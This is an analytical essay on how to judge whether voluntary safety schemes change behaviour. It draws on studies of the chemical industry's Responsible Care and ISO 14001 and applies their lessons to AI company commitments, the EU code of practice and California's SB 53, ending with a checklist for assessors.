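Researchers have made that comparison for the early years of Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry launched in 1989 after the disaster at Bhopal in India had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The trade association required all its members to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. They assessed their own progress, and in those early years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

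King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a government register of toxic emissions, weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Selection into Responsible Care ran in the opposite direction from the invented example. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good name. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore have made the programme look worse than it was. An assessor can't simply lower a scheme's estimated effect on the assumption that the best companies join.

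Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members than that it slowed them down. In their main test, the gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, though that version relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

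Because the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, many members could truthfully have announced large cuts. The comparison can't rule out that Responsible Care contributed to the wider improvement by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

### ISO 14001 and the case for audits

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for environmental management. A facility has to review its practices, write an improvement plan and make named people responsible for it. Setting this up and having an outside auditor check it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. The standard didn't require a facility to show that it had polluted less or broken fewer rules.

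Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities covered by air pollution law, 151 of which had been certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification cut the share of time a facility spent in breach of the rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to certify, given its past breaches, inspections, emissions, size and neighbourhood, and used these estimates to adjust for selection when comparing certified and uncertified facilities. Facilities that had been in breach about half the time were more likely to certify than those that always or never complied.

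Before adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the 25-day difference therefore seems to depend on the statistical model. The result held up in several versions of that model, but each required assumptions about why facilities joined. The study measured breaches over 2000 and 2001 but counted a facility as certified if it joined at any time up to December 2001, so some of the good conduct may have come before the certificate.

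In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), the same two researchers reported that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Other researchers have been less optimistic about environmental management systems. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists three of their studies, including a later one by King and Lenox with Ann Terlaak.

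Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 may have worked where Responsible Care didn't because outside audits stopped companies from joining and then doing nothing. Managers and regulators they interviewed often gave this explanation, but the study did not test it.

Responsible Care later provided a test, because from 2005 its members had to get certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of this change on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Both studies could have missed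 a modest benefit, but they make it hard to argue that adding an auditor is enough.

One possible reason is that the audits came too late. According to Quality Digest, 87% of what Responsible Care required went beyond the law in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. An audit that only checks whether a company obeys the law will not change much.

The reward may also have differed. An ISO 14001 certificate belongs to one facility, which can show it to customers, and Ford was requiring its suppliers to get one. Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association that companies might have wanted to join anyway, and much of its benefit was a better reputation for the whole industry, including non-members. The studies measured different things as well. A management system may help a company file its reports on time and follow its permit without reducing its emissions.

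The safest lesson for AI is that an audit needs a demanding standard and consequences for failing. In Gujarat, pollution auditors had better incentives and the regulator punished the worst plants, and pollution fell.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

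The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. A company might protect its weights well but, for good security reasons, not disclose how. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights was a poor fit for them.

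High scores are hard to interpret too. Part of the search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed that July, so OpenAI could earn points for work it was already doing before it signed. The six highest scorers were all among the first seven signatories and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They may have signed early because they already had safety programmes. The study measures how much evidence of compliance companies published, and without earlier scores it cannot show a change.

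Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did about each part of it. The White House accord of September 2026 has deadlines but requires no such report.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. In 2025 METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the promise can't have prompted them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing is better evidence than the total that the promise had an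 effect, though it shows only that the companies wrote policies.

### The EU code of practice

Most large developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, though xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. No published study appears to have measured whether signing changed what any of these companies did, and a convincing study would be difficult. The safety chapter requires signatories to have a framework for managing severe risks, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had each published one before the code existed. Checking only for a framework would therefore show no difference between Meta and the five signatories, and no change in any of them since the code was introduced.

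Most of the better evidence isn't public. Signatories send detailed safety reports on their most capable models to the Commission's AI Office, and the code asks them to publish summaries only where that would help to assess or reduce the risk. When developers do publish safety documentation, outsiders can at least measure how long after the model's release it appears. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, before the code was finished, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. If signatories have since shortened such gaps and Meta hasn't, that would be some evidence that the code has worked. But Meta is the only large company that refused to sign, so a change in its strategy could produce the same pattern.

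Enforcement of the EU's AI Act can't yet show whether developers are obeying it. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European cases are also slow. Under the Digital Services Act, an earlier law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. A few months without fines would therefore be normal even if developers were ignoring the AI Act.

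When cases do arrive, comparing their numbers could easily mislead, because the Commission plans to question signatories less than other developers. Suppose both groups break the rules in 10% of their releases, and the Commission examines 20% of signatories' releases and 60% of the others'. If it detects every breach in the releases it examines, it will find two breaches per hundred releases among signatories and six among the rest. The code would seem to have cut violations by two-thirds, even though signatories broke the rules just as often and were only inspected less. The Commission could avoid this by examining a random sample of releases from each group in equal depth.

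### An assessor's checklist

The chemical studies had thousands of facilities to compare, but there may be only a dozen frontier developers. Suppose six get certified and six don't, and that changes in developers' safety scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Even if the scheme had no effect, the average changes of the two groups would differ by five points or more about 39% of the time. An assessor of an AI scheme therefore has to look closely at what individual developers did and at the order of events.

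1. **What behaviour changed, and when?** The most convincing change matches a published condition and follows it closely. Anthropic's new safeguard for Fable 5 is a good example, because it blocked the technique that had led to the suspension. The assessor should ask for dated internal plans, since a developer may have intended to add a safeguard anyway. Developers may also start work as soon as they hear of a scheme, so "before" has to mean before the announcement.

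2. **How often does anyone fail or lose a certificate?** A scheme that nobody fails may have excellent members or a weak certifier. TRUSTe's record of two revocations in ten years would look the same in either case, so the assessor needs independent rechecks. A few will not be enough. If rechecks of 20 randomly chosen certificates find no false passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The count should include applications that developers withdrew before a decision, as some of these will be failures in disguise.

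3. **Did the rewards arrive on time?** The assessor should record when each developer applied, when it met the conditions and when it got what the promisor had offered. Unfinished cases must stay in the figures. If six developers wait 30 days for approval and four others are still waiting after 120, the average wait among approved developers is 30 days, but four in ten have had nothing. The assessor should also check whether any developer got the reward without meeting the conditions.

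4. **What did uncertified rivals do?** If they improved just as much, either the whole industry was getting safer or the scheme influenced outsiders. Interviews and release dates may help to tell these apart. If rivals released sooner and took customers, the scheme may not last. The assessor should also ask whether certified developers moved their riskiest work out of its reach, for example by keeping a model for internal use.

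5. **What was happening before the scheme began?** Without this, the assessor can't answer the first or fourth question. It is also the easiest evidence to lose.

### Collecting the evidence in advance

The promisor should measure developers at least twice before it announces the scheme, because one reading can't show whether a group was already improving. It needs the same information from developers that are unlikely to join. The minimum is:

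- scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, with some questions that developers never see;
- the time each developer spends on safety testing before a release;
- known jailbreaks, how serious they were and how quickly the developer fixed them;
- staff and computing power devoted to safety;
- planned release dates and safeguards.

A developer can store a model with its safeguards so that an assessor can test it years later using better methods. This gives AI an advantage over chemicals, since nobody can now measure what a chimney emitted in 1989. Testing the stored model won't show how the company made its decisions or how well it guarded the weights, so someone has to record those at the time.

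Incident reports are an imperfect measure of whether a scheme has worked. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Even with a good channel, more reports may only mean that developers have become more honest. The share of known faults that developers reported themselves is therefore worth tracking alongside the number of reports.

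A promisor can also learn about a scheme's effects by introducing parts of it in random order. It should test every frontier model for the worst dangers, but it could randomly choose which releases get an extra review of, say, security against insiders, and tell the developers early enough to prepare. Better security in the chosen releases would suggest that the review made a difference. Being sure would take many releases, and the comparison would be less clear if a developer improved security for the whole company, since its other releases would benefit too.

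California has a good opportunity to collect this evidence. Its transparency law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, whether or not they later volunteer for an audit. Singer and colleagues say one of the law's main aims is to produce evidence for future policy, and report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's separate scheme for approving private certifiers may not be ready until 2028. If officials use 2027 to gather comparable figures from every developer covered by SB 53, they can later see whether those that chose certification changed their practices or carried on as before.
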